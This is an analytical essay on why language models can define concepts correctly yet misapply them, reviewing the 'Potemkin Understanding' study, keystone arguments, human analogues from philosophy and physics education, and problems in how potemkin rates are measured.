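# Gaps Between Explaining a Concept and Applying It in Language Models

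## What counts as explaining a concept and what counts as applying it

Language models can often define a concept correctly and then get a simple instance of it wrong. Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) give an example from GPT-4o in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*. They asked the model to explain an ABAB rhyme scheme, in which the first line rhymes with the third and the second with the fourth, and it did so clearly and correctly. They then asked it to complete a poem in that scheme, and it filled in a word that did not rhyme. When they asked whether the words rhymed, it answered that they did not.

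Each of these answers is unremarkable alone, but the combination is strange because the model could both state the rule and detect that its own line broke it. Mancoridis and colleagues write that no human would give this set of answers. That seems a little strong, since people do knowingly write bad rhymes, but they would usually look for a better word.

A language model is a neural network trained on a very large body of text to predict what comes next, one word or piece of a word at a time. Developers then train it further to follow instructions and answer questions. The term has broadened over the years. *Agentic Large Language Models*, a textbook by van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), also uses it for models that process images, computer code and commands to other software.

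A chain of thought is intermediate text that a model writes before its answer, such as the steps of a sum. Each new word depends on the text before it, so these steps can change the answer. A reasoning model has been trained to write a long chain of thought before answering, usually by reinforcement learning (rewarding outputs that turn out well). GPT-4o is not a reasoning model. A model that first writes out the rhyme rule and checks a few candidate words against it may catch the mistake before it writes the line.

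### Five forms of application, two directions

Explanation, in what follows, means a correct definition of a concept, statement of a rule or description of a procedure, given in words. Application means using the concept on an instance, and researchers test it in several forms:

- **Classifying** is judging whether an instance falls under the concept: is this verse ABAB?
- **Generating** is producing an instance, usually under some constraint, such as an ABAB verse about rain.
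- **Editing** is changing an instance so that it does or does not fall under the concept. Mancoridis and colleagues hid part of a haiku, for example, and asked what would complete it.
- **Choosing** is picking an action in a situation that the concept bears on. A model that has explained dominant strategies (moves that are best whatever the opponent does) might have to make a move in a game that has one.
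- **Executing** is carrying out the steps of a procedure that the model already knows or that the prompt supplies, such as long multiplication of two given numbers.

A model can do well on some of these tasks and badly on others. The tasks also differ in how often a guess succeeds. Guessing gets about half of yes-or-no classifications right but almost never produces a correct sonnet. Execution tasks get harder as the procedure gets longer, because one mistake at step 40 can spoil the result even if the model followed the first 39 steps perfectly.

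A model has an explanation-application gap when it explains a concept correctly but fails to apply it, or applies it correctly but fails to explain it. A model that defines a sonnet incorrectly and then writes poems that fit its definition does not have this gap, because its explanation and its application are both wrong.

Native speakers can apply rules of grammar that they could not state, and models can show the same gap. In *Beyond Prediction*, Liu, Wan and Liu (2026) showed four models 100 or 200 labelled examples of a hidden rule. The models then labelled new examples with 67% to 83% accuracy. The researchers also asked the models to state the rule, then applied the stated rules to the same new examples. Accuracy was only 50% to 63%, compared with 50% for guessing.

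### Knowing that and knowing how

The philosopher Gilbert Ryle drew the classic version of this distinction in *Knowing How and Knowing That* (1945), which attacks the view that acting intelligently means first considering true propositions and then acting on them. Ryle imagines a clever chess player who tells a stupid opponent every rule and tactical maxim. The opponent can recite them all from memory but may still play stupidly, because memorising them does not enable him to see which maxim fits the position on the board or how to follow it.

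Ryle uses a regress borrowed from Lewis Carroll to argue that he does not simply lack one more piece of knowledge about how to apply the maxims. A pupil understands the premises and conclusion of an argument but does not see that the conclusion follows. The teacher adds that if the premises are true, the conclusion is true. The pupil accepts this too, and still does not see it. Another truth of the same kind will not help, because the pupil would have to apply that one too. In Ryle's words, "it requires intelligence not only to discover truths, but also to apply them". Ryle also describes the opposite case, a sharp pupil who argues well without ever having heard of formal logic.

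The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge How* describes a modern group of "intellectualists" who reject Ryle's conclusion. They hold that knowing how to swim is knowing a proposition, namely that such-and-such is a way to swim. The obvious objection is that an instructor can point at a swimmer and tell you "that is a way you could swim", and you may correctly believe it and still not know how to swim. Many intellectualists respond that you know the proposition in the wrong way, by observation and not "practically". Critics find this obscure, or suspect that knowing a proposition "practically" is just know-how under another name. The dispute matters less for the study of language models than it might seem, because both camps can accept that someone may recite the right proposition and be unable to act on it. They disagree about how to describe what is missing.

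Psychologists draw a related distinction between declarative knowledge, which is the facts, rules and strategies a person can state, and procedural knowledge, which shows in skilled performance. *Metacognitive Skill Learning* (2026) traces the distinction to Ryle and gives the example of a tennis player, who may learn the technique of a serve as a set of statements but needs procedural knowledge to hit one with the right timing. *Toward Knowledge-Centric AI* (2026) summarises one influential account, in which people acquire procedural knowledge by compiling declarative knowledge into procedures.

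The best-known evidence that people can learn a skill without learning facts about it comes from a patient known as HM. After brain surgery for epilepsy, HM could not form new memories of facts or events, but over ten trials he got better at tracing a star that he could see only in a mirror. However, someone had to tell him again what the task was before each trial. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some philosophers argue from this that his skill also involved factual knowledge.

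Neither pair fits language models exactly. According to the same encyclopedia entry, knowing how to perform a task differs from knowing how to explain how one does it, which suggests that explaining is a separate skill. A language model generates both the definition and the poem as text, so a good definition may show mainly that the model is good at writing definitions. "Explanation" and "application" are safer words because they describe what the model did without assuming what kind of knowledge it used.

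### Putting a number on the gap

In a hypothetical example, a model defines 30 concepts correctly. A researcher excludes any concepts it defines incorrectly, because the gap only exists where the model can give a correct explanation. The researcher then writes 20 yes-or-no items for each remaining concept, half of them true instances, for 600 in total. The model gets 150 wrong, an error rate of 25%.

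That sounds moderate until one remembers that a coin would get 300 wrong. Chance correction rescales the error rate so that 0 means perfect and 1 means no better than guessing:

corrected error = error rate ÷ error rate from guessing = 0.25 ÷ 0.50 = 0.50

For yes-or-no items, this doubles the error rate. Mancoridis and colleagues do the same for such tasks when they compute their "potemkin rate", the share of application questions that a model gets wrong on concepts it has defined correctly. With four answer options, guessing fails 75% of the time, so the same 25% would become 33%.

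The corrected figure can be read as the share of items the model guessed on, although real errors need not be guesses. A model that knew 300 of the answers and tossed a coin for the other 300 would also get about 150 wrong. A model that consistently misreads a concept can do worse than chance and score above 1. The correction also depends on a balanced set of items. If 80% of them were true instances, a model that always answered "yes" would get 20% wrong, or 40% after doubling, without using the concepts at all.

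The total also doesn't show where the errors fall. The model might get 5 of 20 items wrong on every concept, and so apply all 30 unreliably. Or it might get 10 of 20 wrong on fifteen concepts and none wrong on the rest, and so apply half the concepts perfectly and the other half no better than a coin flip. If errors cluster this way, the effective sample size is also closer to 30 concepts than to 600 items, which makes the total much less precise than it looks.

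### Why the number alone does not prove a gap

The items may be harder than the definitions. A definition of a haiku appears on many web pages, while deciding whether a new poem is a haiku takes syllable counting, so a 25% error rate might mostly reflect mistakes in counting. Giving the same items to people who can define the concepts would test this. If they also got 25% wrong, the result would not be peculiar to the model. Mancoridis and colleagues respond with examples of failures that people who understand the concept would not make. These examples show that difficulty cannot explain every error, but they don't show how many errors it does explain.

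As another check, Liu and colleagues put the correct rule in the prompt. The models were then substantially more accurate on the new examples than they had been with their own stated rules. This suggests that they could use an explicit rule when it was correct, and that the weak point was the rules they had come up with. *When Local Definitions Are Missing* (November 2026), which tests newer models, includes 1,244 items in which the prompt gives a word a new meaning. The two GPT models tested, GPT-5.6-terra and GPT-6-astra, rarely had trouble applying the given definition. It is therefore hard to argue that current models are generally unable to use a stated definition.

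**Label noise.** The right answers are easy to determine for rhymes but much harder for psychological biases, for which Mancoridis and colleagues had behavioural scientists label posts from a Reddit forum. Suppose that 10% of the labels in the invented test are wrong. A flawless model would then appear to miss 60 of the 600 items, and doubling this error rate to correct for chance would give an apparent gap of 20%. If the label errors are independent of the model's errors, an observed error rate of 25% corresponds to a true rate of just under 19%, or 37.5% after chance correction instead of 50%. Mistakes in grading the definitions also distort the results, because accepting a wrong definition means testing a concept that the model never explained correctly.

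A model may have the relevant ability but score lower because of how the researcher asks. *Assessing the Impact of Language Disparity on Multilingual Linguistic Ability* (2026) compares linguistic ability measured from the probabilities a model assigns to text with ability measured by asking the model questions in a prompt. The probability measure is usually higher. But the difference also appears in base models, which have not yet been trained to act as assistants, so part of it probably comes from the mismatch between the two formats. In the base versions of Google's Gemma 3, for the languages with the most available text, the difference shrank from 0.473 in the smallest model to 0.070 in the largest. Small gaps can also be misleading. For languages with very little text, the difference stayed below 0.05 as models grew because accuracy on the probability measure was already close to chance,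 which left little room for a gap.

Equal averages do not rule out a gap either, because mismatches in opposite directions can cancel out. A model might explain 20 of 30 concepts correctly and also apply 20 correctly. These may be the same 20 concepts, but the overlap could be as small as 10. In that case, there are 10 concepts the model can explain but not apply, and another 10 it can apply but not explain.

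Something like this seems to have happened in *Scaffolding the Strategist* (Singh, 2026), a study of economic reasoning about two competing firms that choose where to locate and what to charge. In one condition, Singh prompted GPT-5-mini, a reasoning model, to state the relevant principles, then make predictions, then decide. The model identified the right principle in seven of 27 responses (25.9%) and got the execution right in seven, and Singh concludes that the gap had closed. Yet Singh also reports a gap of four responses (14.8%) in the same results. If that figure counts responses with the right principle and the wrong execution, only three responses got both right, and another four got the execution right without the principle.

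Composite scores can cause similar trouble. *InvestPhilBench* (Chen and Qu, 2026) tests whether models can reconstruct the decision procedures of well-known investors. On one set of questions, a Claude model scored 0.932 on a composite of several metrics, while the leading models scored about 0.77 on a separate measure that checked each step of the procedure. Chen and Qu think the composite rewards fluent prose, though they treat their model results as preliminary.

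The remedy is to compare explanation and application on the same items and count the disagreements in each direction. Liu and colleagues did this with Alibaba's open model Qwen2.5-72B. The model's direct answer was right while its stated rule gave the wrong label on 84 new examples, and the rule gave the right label while the direct answer was wrong on 18. If both kinds of disagreement were equally likely, a split at least this uneven would occur about twice in 100 billion tries.

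## Why exams treat a good explanation as proof of understanding

A teacher may check whether a pupil understands haikus by asking only for a definition and an example or two. By contrast, if a program classifies X-rays well, engineers expect it to do well on similar X-rays, but nobody concludes that it understands vision. Mancoridis and colleagues point out that researchers treat language models more like the pupil, giving them school exams and mathematics competitions meant for people and taking a high score as a sign that the model understands the subject. The paper sets out what would have to be true for this inference to be reasonable.

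### The keystone argument

Let X be the set of all strings of text relevant to the concept of a haiku, including poems and candidate definitions. An interpretation of the concept is a function f that labels each string in X as valid (1) or invalid (0). Exactly one interpretation, f*, is correct. Let H be the set of interpretations that people might have, and M the set that language models might have. Any interpretation in H other than f* is a way for a person to misunderstand haikus.

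Even with only 20 poems, there would be 2^20, or about a million, possible ways to sort them into haiku and non-haiku. Mancoridis and colleagues think exams work on people because people interpret a concept in very few of the possible ways. Someone who believes that the lines of a haiku have five, eight and five syllables will make the same mistake every time, so one well-chosen poem is enough to reveal it.

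A keystone is a minimal set S of strings such that the only f in H that agrees with f* on all of S is f* itself. "Minimal" means that this would no longer hold if any string were removed from S. If a person gets the whole keystone right, no human misunderstanding is consistent with their answers.

Suppose that people only ever make two mistakes about haikus. Some believe in 5-8-5, and others accept any poem of three lines.

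| Interpretation | 5-7-5 poem | 5-8-5 poem | 4-7-5 poem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct (f*) | accept | reject | reject |
| Person who believes in 5-8-5 | reject | accept | reject |
| Person who accepts any three lines | accept | accept | accept |
| Hypothetical model | accept | reject | accept |

The 5-7-5 poem is a poor test because the person who accepts any three lines gets it right. The 5-8-5 poem is a keystone on its own because both kinds of mistaken person accept it, so a person who rejects it must have the correct interpretation. But the model in the last row also rejects it and then accepts a 4-7-5 poem, a combination of answers that no person in the example gives.

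Mancoridis and colleagues say a model has "potemkin understanding" when its interpretation matches f* on a whole keystone but differs from f* on some other string. Each string where they differ, such as the 4-7-5 poem here, is a potemkin. The name comes from Potemkin villages, which were facades with nothing behind them.

Keystones are valid tests for models if models misunderstand only in human ways. The proof takes two lines:

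1. Suppose that M lies inside H, and that a model with interpretation f gets every string in a keystone S right.
2. Then f is in H and agrees with f* on S, so f = f* by the definition of a keystone.

The paper states this result for M = H, but it also holds if M lies inside H, because mistakes that only people make do no harm. A particular test requires even less. A model may interpret the concept in a way no person would, but if it also gets the keystone wrong, it fails the exam, as it should. The test is misleading only when a model has such an interpretation and still gets the keystone right.

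The proof is short because nearly all its content is in the premise that some set of questions is a keystone for people. In their main test, Mancoridis and colleagues use a single question, the definition, because "we have faith" that people who can clearly define a haiku have understood it. This is an empirical claim that the formalism cannot establish. A definition is just another string in X, so a person who has memorized it may be right about that string and wrong about the poems. If such people exist, the definition is not a keystone even for humans. The paper nearly concedes this for the quadratic formula, saying that one may want to see a student apply the formula a few times before concluding that the student understands it.

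### Physics students who can state Newton's laws

Some of the best evidence on the claim comes from physics teaching. Halloun and Hestenes (1985), in *The initial knowledge state of college physics students*, tested nearly 1,500 students at Arizona State University. They used the most common mistakes from earlier written answers about motion as the wrong options in a multiple-choice test. Scores rose by only about 14% during a conventional lecture course. The rise was the same under four professors with very different styles, one of whom had twice won awards for teaching. Students who earned an A averaged only about 75% on the test at the end of the course, although their grades depended almost entirely on exams full of physics problems.

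*Force Concept Inventory* (Hestenes, Wells and Swackhamer, 1992) presents a test that makes students choose between Newton's concepts and common-sense alternatives. One question describes a head-on collision between a large truck and a small car. By Newton's third law, each exerts the same force on the other. In regular high-school classes in Arizona, 21% of students chose that answer before the course and 33% after it. After the course, 66% still thought the truck exerted the greater force.

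These scores do not show whether the students could state the law. In *Who needs Physics Education Research!?*, Hestenes (1998) reports that in a typical university course nearly 80% of students could state it at the start, while fewer than 15% fully understood it at the end. He gives only class totals, but if both cover the same students, then even if everyone who understood the law could also state it, at least about 65% of the class (80 minus 15) could state it but did not fully understand it. That is roughly four in five of those who could state it. "Fully understood" is a demanding standard, and some students presumably dropped out, but the gap is too large for either point to make the definition a keystone.

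The same research gives good support to the other part of the argument, that human misunderstandings are few and structured. The Force Concept Inventory covers 28 misconceptions, and a companion paper, *Common sense concepts about motion*, surveys and classifies students' beliefs in more detail. The 20 students Swackhamer interviewed about their answers were so predictable that they might have been reciting earlier interviews. Many students think of a collision as a struggle in which the stronger side pushes harder. This belief leads to the answer about the truck and to similar answers about one student pushing another away.

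The test also shows how much work it takes to find a real keystone. In interviews, students who understood Newton's concepts rarely chose wrong answers, but students who didn't often chose right answers for the wrong reasons. This happened so often on one question about how forces combine that a later version of the test dropped it. Hestenes and colleagues therefore put little weight on any single question and look for a consistent pattern across the whole test. They could learn this only by interviewing students who had answered correctly, and people who use benchmarks seldom follow up on correct answers in this way.

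Teaching can narrow the gap a good deal. Wells replaced lectures with laboratory work and class discussion, and the share of his students who got the truck question right rose from 17% to 90%. Hestenes also interviewed 16 first-year graduate students and found three who did not understand the third law. All three recognised and corrected their mistakes as he guided them through the interview. GPT-4o was a little similar in that it wrote a line that did not rhyme and then identified the error, but it needed only a plain question to do so.

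### Logic and statistics

In the psychologist Peter Wason's selection task, four cards show A, B, 4 and 7, and each has a letter on one side and a number on the other. People are asked which cards they must turn over to check the rule that every card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other. The answer is the A, which would break the rule if its number were odd, and the 7, which most people miss but which would break the rule if its letter were a vowel.

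*The Effects of Graduate Training on Reasoning* (Lehman, Lempert and Nisbett) puts the success rate at about 20%. It rose to about 60% when Cheng and Holyoak (1985), in *Pragmatic Reasoning Schemas*, gave people a permission rule with the same logical form: to take action A, one must first satisfy precondition P. So people could do the reasoning, but whether they did depended on how the problem presented the rule. Lehman and colleagues also describe a 1986 experiment in which Cheng, Holyoak, Nisbett and Oliver found that neither an intensive training session on conditional rules nor an entire course in logic improved performance, but a brief lesson on obligations did.

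Critics have since questioned whether the task in that experiment was a valid measure of reasoning. Attridge, Aberdein and Inglis (2016), in *Does studying logic improve logical reasoning?*, used a more sophisticated task and found that students who had studied logic before improved over a course in formal logic, but beginners did not. These results don't establish that people know the rule for "if" and fail to use it, because students who have taken a logic course may still not be able to state the rule.

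Statistics teachers are a better test because explaining p-values is part of their job. A p-value is the probability of getting data at least as extreme as those observed if the null hypothesis (usually that there is no effect) is true. In *Misinterpretations of Significance*, Haller and Krauss (2002) showed psychologists at German universities six statements about a result with p = 0.01. All six were common misreadings, such as that the result gives the probability that the null hypothesis is true. Haller and Krauss warned participants in the instructions that possibly none of the statements was correct.

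Gigerenzer, Krauss and Vitouch (2004), in *The Null Ritual*, report the results:

| Group | Number | Accepted at least one false statement | Average number accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychology students | 44 | 100% | 2.5 of 6 |
| Lecturers and professors not teaching statistics | 39 | 90% | 2.0 of 6 |
| Statistics teachers | 30 | 80% | 1.9 of 6 |

The figure of 80% overstates the teachers' confusion, since it includes anyone who got even one of the six statements wrong. Still, they got about 32% of the statements wrong, and 73% of them thought that the p-value gave the probability of wrongly rejecting the null hypothesis. Nobody asked them to define a p-value first, so some may have been unable to explain it either. Gigerenzer and colleagues mention an Israeli study by Falk and Greenbaum that comes closer to testing the gap between explaining and applying. Students there read an article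 that explicitly warned against these mistakes, but only 13% chose the correct answer, "None of the statements is correct".

### Knowledge that people have and do not use

Psychologists call knowledge "inert" when a person can produce it on request but does not think of it when it would help. In *Analogical Problem Solving* (1980), Gick and Holyoak had people read about a general who captures a fortress by splitting an army into small groups that converge from several directions. They then asked how a doctor could destroy a tumour with rays without harming the tissue around it. The solution is to aim several weak rays at the tumour from different sides, but most people did not make the connection until the experimenters suggested using the story. Lehman and colleagues cite similar results for puzzles such as the Tower of Hanoi, where people who had learned one version did no better on another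 that had the same structure but was described differently.

The truck question never mentions Newton's third law, so a student has to notice that the law applies. The classification questions that Mancoridis and colleagues gave to models name the concept and ask whether an example is a true instance of it, so a failure to notice that the concept is relevant cannot explain a model's wrong answer. Some of the gap between explaining and applying among physics students may therefore come from a harder kind of question, and the two error rates are not directly comparable.

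The "illusion of explanatory depth" is a different gap, between how well people think they can explain something and how well they actually can. In *The Misunderstood Limits of Folk Science* (2002), Rozenblit and Keil asked people to rate how well they understood everyday devices such as zippers and flush toilets. After trying to explain in detail how the devices worked, people rated their understanding lower. If anything, this supports the use of exams, because having to explain revealed ignorance that people had not noticed in themselves.

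### Skill without an explanation

All those people could presumably work a zipper, so the study also illustrates the reverse gap, being able to do something without being able to explain it. The classic laboratory case is Arthur Reber's *Implicit Learning of Artificial Grammars* (1967). Participants memorised strings of letters that Reber had generated from a hidden set of rules. He told them only afterwards that there were rules, and asked them to sort new strings by whether they followed them. They did much better than chance, though they could not state the rules. Later researchers have disputed how unconscious this knowledge is, since participants can often report fragments, such as which pairs of letters tend to go together.

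People can also give confident explanations that have little to do with what they did. Nisbett and Wilson, in *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), describe shoppers who judged the quality of four identical pairs of stockings. The shoppers chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. None of them named position as a reason, and when the experimenters asked about it, nearly all denied that it had any effect. Explaining a particular choice is different from defining a concept, but the result gives some reason to doubt that people explain their own skills by looking up the rules they used.

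The keystone framework does not fit Reber's participants well. X includes definitions as well as examples, so someone who sorts every string correctly but cannot recognise the correct statement of the rules has an f that differs from f*, and therefore counts as misunderstanding the grammar. Splitting X into definitions and examples could fix this, but then calling a definition a keystone would mean claiming that people who get the definitions right also get the examples right, which is the point in dispute.

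### A weaker claim about exams

Evidence from physics shows that students often memorise definitions and standard problems and pass exams without much understanding. This refutes the claim that definitions are keystones in the strict sense, and therefore also the claim that no human could give a potemkin pattern of answers.

But I don't think it refutes the reason for caring about the pattern. Exams only need explaining and applying to be strongly correlated in people, so that a good definition makes it much more likely, though not certain, that the student can use the concept. The question about models is whether this correlation is weaker.

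Suppose a student can apply 50 of 100 concepts, and correctly defines 45 of those 50 and 15 of the rest. The student can apply 45 of the 60 concepts they define, so a correct definition raises the probability that they can apply a concept from 50% to 75%. Now suppose a model can also apply 50 of the 100, but correctly defines all of those and 45 of the rest. It can apply only 50 of the 95 concepts it defines, or 53%, so a correct definition from the model is almost no evidence that it can apply the concept.

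Real models resemble the second case in at least one respect, since those that Mancoridis and colleagues tested defined nearly every concept correctly. If a model almost always gets the definition right, asking for it does little to show which concepts the model can use. It is harder to say whether people are much better. Finding out would require asking a sample of people for the same definitions and giving them the same application questions, and the physics results are a reason not to assume the answer.

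### Measurement invariance

Psychologists who design tests have a name for the condition that an exam must meet before one can compare two populations with it. A test has measurement invariance if the chance of each answer depends only on the ability it is supposed to measure, and not on which group the test-taker belongs to:

P(answer | ability, group) = P(answer | ability)

This requires only that people with the same ability have the same chance of getting each question right, whichever group they belong to. The two groups' average scores can still differ, because one group may have more of the ability.

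Only two of Hestenes's 16 graduate students, both Chinese, showed a perfect understanding of the physics in the interviews. One of them had missed several questions on the written test because of poor English. A fluent reader with the same grasp of physics would have scored higher, so for this student the test partly measured English.

A language model may find a concept easier to define than a person with the same ability to apply it, because the model has trained on many copies of the definition. Researchers could check for this by comparing definitions from models and people with the same application scores. Suppose that, among test-takers who get 60% of the application questions right, models define 95% of the concepts correctly and people only 50%. The definition question would then be easier for models at equal ability, and a researcher who used it to infer ability would overestimate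 the models' ability.

The check assumes that the application questions measure the same thing in both groups, and they might not. Counting syllables, for instance, may be harder for a model than for a child who understands haikus no better. Test designers usually address this problem by matching the groups on questions they have independent reason to trust in both. Finding such questions is difficult but familiar work when comparing people of different nationalities, but it is much less clear which questions deserve that trust when comparing people with language models.

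## Defining and using 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology

Mancoridis and colleagues tested only models, without comparing them to people. They asked a model to define a concept and, if the definition was correct, counted how often the model used the concept incorrectly.

The seven models were OpenAI's GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, Meta's Llama 3.3, Alibaba's Qwen2-VL, and DeepSeek's V3 and R1. All date from 2024 or early 2025, so the results come from models that are now several generations old.

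The 32 concepts come from literature, psychology and game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose outcome depends on what others decide. Some are familiar, such as analogy and the sunk cost fallacy (continuing with something because of what one has already put into it). Others, such as accismus (pretending to refuse something one wants), would be unfamiliar to most educated people.

| Domain | Definitions | Classifying | Generating | Editing |
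|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 literary techniques | 84 | 840 | 84 | 84 |
| 9 game-theory concepts | 63 | 630 | 63 | 630 |
| 11 psychological biases | 77 | 560 | 77 | 77 |
| Total | 224 | 2,030 | 224 | 791 |

These counts from Mancoridis and colleagues add up to 3,269, but the paper gives a total of 3,159 labelled data points. The researchers dropped some answers in the wrong format, which may explain the difference.

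### Grading the definitions

The researchers graded all 224 definitions themselves. To pass, a definition of a Shakespearean sonnet had to give the rhyme scheme ABAB CDCD EFEF GG and say that the whole poem is in iambic pentameter. The models got 211 of the definitions (94.2%) right.

This step depends on how strict the grader is, and models are poor substitutes for human graders. *Large Language Models Have Unreliable Understanding of Software Engineering Terminology* (2026) tested whether models could tell correct definitions of technical terms from falsified ones. GPT-5.2 without reasoning accepted only 16.3% of the correct definitions. With reasoning, it usually analysed the definitions accurately but then applied a stricter standard than correctness requires. A repeat of the potemkin study with a model as the grader might discard most of the concepts before testing whether models could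 apply them.

### Building the application questions

For the classification questions on literature, the researchers wrote some examples and took others from recent poetry competitions, choosing poems too new to be in the models' training data. Economics PhD students wrote the game theory examples. In both domains, each concept had five true instances and five false ones.

The psychology questions use 40 posts from r/AmIOverreacting, a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they are overreacting. Three psychologists hired through the freelance marketplace Upwork judged each post for two biases, and the majority decided the label. In one post, a 19-year-old man worries about a girlfriend who guards her phone and never shows him her photos. The psychologists judged whether he showed naive cynicism (assuming that others are more selfish than you are) and the spotlight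 effect (overestimating how much others notice you). They had a definition of each bias, while the question that Mancoridis and colleagues quote for the models gives only the concept's name.

All seven models answered the same 290 classification questions. The 2,030 answers are therefore less independent than they look, since one wrong label can count against every model.

For generation, each model wrote one example of each concept under some constraints:

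- In literature, the researchers combined a random theme, a rule of form and a required word. A model might have to write an example about friendship that used dialogue and included the word "gravity". The researchers marked the results themselves.
- In game theory, the constraints concerned the players' payoffs, and a program checked the answers.
- In psychology, the example had to show two named biases and avoid a third, and psychologists judged whether it did.

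In the editing questions, models filled gaps in literary examples, changed games so that they did or did not fit a concept, and added one line of dialogue to a Reddit post to introduce or remove a bias.

### A haiku and a symmetric game

In an example from Mancoridis and colleagues, GPT-4o correctly defined a haiku as three lines of five, seven and five syllables. They then gave it a poem to complete, whose first line was a blank followed by "man". The other two lines, "It's better for you to wane" and "Let it float away", have seven and five syllables. The blank therefore needed four syllables, as in "Melancholy", but GPT-4o answered "Old".

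The model seems more likely to have completed a common phrase without counting syllables than to have miscounted them, though the answer alone cannot show this. Language models are often bad at counting syllables because they process text in chunks that don't line up with syllables, but "Old man" is three syllables short, a large error for such a short line.

In the game-theory example, Llama 3.3 explained that a symmetric game gives the same payoffs to each player regardless of who they are. Its task was to change a game so that it was no longer symmetric, and it produced this one (player 1's payoff comes first in each cell):

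| | Player 2 plays A | Player 2 plays B |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 plays A** | 2, 2 | 2, 1 |
| **Player 1 plays B** | 1, 2 | 1, 1 |

If one player plays A and the other plays B, whoever plays A gets 2 and whoever plays B gets 1, so the game is still symmetric.

Llama could have answered correctly by changing any single number in the table, such as a 2 to a 3. In a symmetric game, each of player 1's payoffs must equal the payoff that player 2 would get if the players swapped moves, so changing just one number breaks the symmetry.

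### What the potemkin rates mean

The overall potemkin rates were 0.55 for classification, 0.40 for generation and 0.40 for editing. The classification rate is doubled to correct for guessing, so the models misclassified about 27% of the examples. The other two are plain error rates.

The paper doubles error rates only for tasks on which a guess is right half the time, and the captions mention doubling only for classification. The reported error rates for generation and editing are therefore not doubled, and halving them to 20% would understate the errors.

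The results by domain confirm that the rates are not doubled. Gemini 2.0 and Qwen2-VL both have a rate of 1.00 for generating game-theory examples, with a standard error of zero. If these rates were doubled, each model would have got half its answers wrong, and the standard error would be above zero. Llama's rate of 0.56 on the same task matches five wrong answers out of nine, whereas half that rate would require two and a half wrong answers.

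The version of Mancoridis and colleagues' paper in the conference proceedings has a different mistake. Its main table gives the overall classification rate as 0.44, which cannot be the average of the seven models' rates because the lowest of them is 0.47. The appendix gives 0.55, which matches the individual results.

The doubling is a reasonable correction, but it changes the ranking. Classification has the fewest errors before the correction and the worst rate after it. Models can also sometimes succeed at editing by luck, since almost any random change to a symmetric game makes it asymmetric. The paper does not correct for this, so the models may be somewhat worse at deliberate editing than 0.40 suggests.

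### Results by domain

Averaging the seven models' results in each domain gives the following rates:

| Domain | Classify (doubled) | Classify (errors) | Generate | Edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Literary techniques | 0.55 | 27% | 0.40 | 0.34 |
| Game theory | 0.42 | 21% | 0.71 | 0.42 |
| Psychological biases | 0.69 | 35% | 0.16 | 0.29 |

The overall editing rate mostly reflects game theory, which supplied 630 of the 791 answers. For example, Gemini's overall rate was 0.43, close to its rate of 0.50 in game theory and well above its rates of 0.25 and 0.09 in the other two domains. Weighting the domains equally would lower the combined rate for all models from 0.40 to about 0.35.

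Of the three domains, game theory was where models did best at classifying and by far the worst at generating. But Gemini's failure rate of 1.00 is based on only nine answers. A model that failed 72% of the time would get nine wrong in a row about once in 20 tries, so the standard error of zero greatly understates the uncertainty.

Some of the constraints also require a lot of calculation. A mixed-strategy Nash equilibrium is a set of randomised strategies in which no player can gain by changing only their own strategy. Finding one for a given game is a standard exercise, but models had to do the reverse and invent payoffs for which, say, player 1 would choose the first action with probability 0.3. A student who understood the concept could easily get this wrong.

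One constraint seems impossible to meet. Some prompts asked for a symmetric game in which every number in the table is different, counting both players' payoffs together. But in a symmetric game, each of player 1's payoffs also appears among player 2's, so no such game exists. This constraint affects at most one of each model's nine answers, and Claude got seven of its nine right, so the constraint cannot explain most of the failures.

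The researchers combined the constraints at random, which also causes problems for the literary techniques. An anapest is a metrical foot of two unstressed syllables followed by a stressed one, so it is hard to see what would count as an anapest about childhood memories that includes a repeated phrase. A model could also write a good paradox and fail because it left out the required word. That would be a failure to follow instructions, and not much evidence about whether the model understands paradoxes.

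Mancoridis and colleagues include another anapest question among their selected examples of errors that people typically would not make. The model had to add something after "Further" to produce an anapest, and it answered "than before". That answer is an anapest on its own, but "further" begins with a stressed syllable, so no phrase that starts with it can be an anapest. Another version of the paper leaves this example out.

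Models wrote convincing examples of psychological biases but disagreed with the psychologists on 35% of the labels for Reddit posts. Labeling is harder because a model writing its own example can choose an obvious case, while a real post gives one side of a quarrel, and the writer's suspicions may be justified.

Some of the labels may also be wrong. Suppose each psychologist judged a post correctly 80% of the time, independently of the others. The majority of three would then be wrong about 10% of the time. If the models' errors were unrelated to these mistakes, the models' true error rate would be about 31% instead of 35%. If the psychologists were right only 70% of the time, about 22% of the labels would be wrong, and the models' true error rate would be about 23%. The paper does not report how often the psychologists agreed, so it is hard to know which case is closer to the truth.

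The doubling is also less reliable in this domain because it requires equal numbers of "yes" and "no" labels. Nobody selected the Reddit posts for that balance, and the paper does not give the split.

The labels for generation and editing raise similar doubts. The main text describes a majority judgement by experts, but according to the appendix, six psychologists each judged all seven models' answers for two concepts. That makes 84 judgements for 77 answers, so most answers can have had only one judge.

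Some of the errors are clear. When asked to add a line that would make a post show the sunk cost fallacy, Qwen2-VL suggested "I don't want to waste any more time arguing about this", which is what someone says when they are giving up. A line meant to show the spotlight effect is harder to judge. The speaker feels watched by everyone but admits that this is probably not true. Mancoridis and colleagues count it as a failure, presumably because the speaker corrects the overestimate, but many people would describe the spotlight effect this way.

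### When nearly every definition is right

The potemkin rate counts only answers that follow a correct definition. This restriction excludes few answers, because the models defined 94.2% of the concepts correctly. If they had guessed on every concept they defined wrongly, including those concepts would raise the classification error rate only from 27.5% to about 29%. The potemkin rate is therefore close to the ordinary error rate on the application questions, or twice that rate for classification.

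The result is still informative, because the models got a substantial share of the questions wrong on concepts they could define. But it doesn't show that the models had a special difficulty in getting from a definition to an instance, since any model that defined nearly everything and was mediocre at the application questions would produce the same figures.

Comparing the concepts a model defined correctly with those it did not would be more informative. The benchmark is badly suited to this because the seven models together gave only about 13 wrong definitions. Harder concepts, of which models could define perhaps half, would be much better.

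### Adding examples to the keystone

Mancoridis and colleagues also simulated a stricter test than asking for a definition alone, requiring a correct definition and up to four correct classifications. They then estimated how often a model that passed would get all ten further classification questions right, which was their criterion for understanding the concept. They left out models that did no better than chance.

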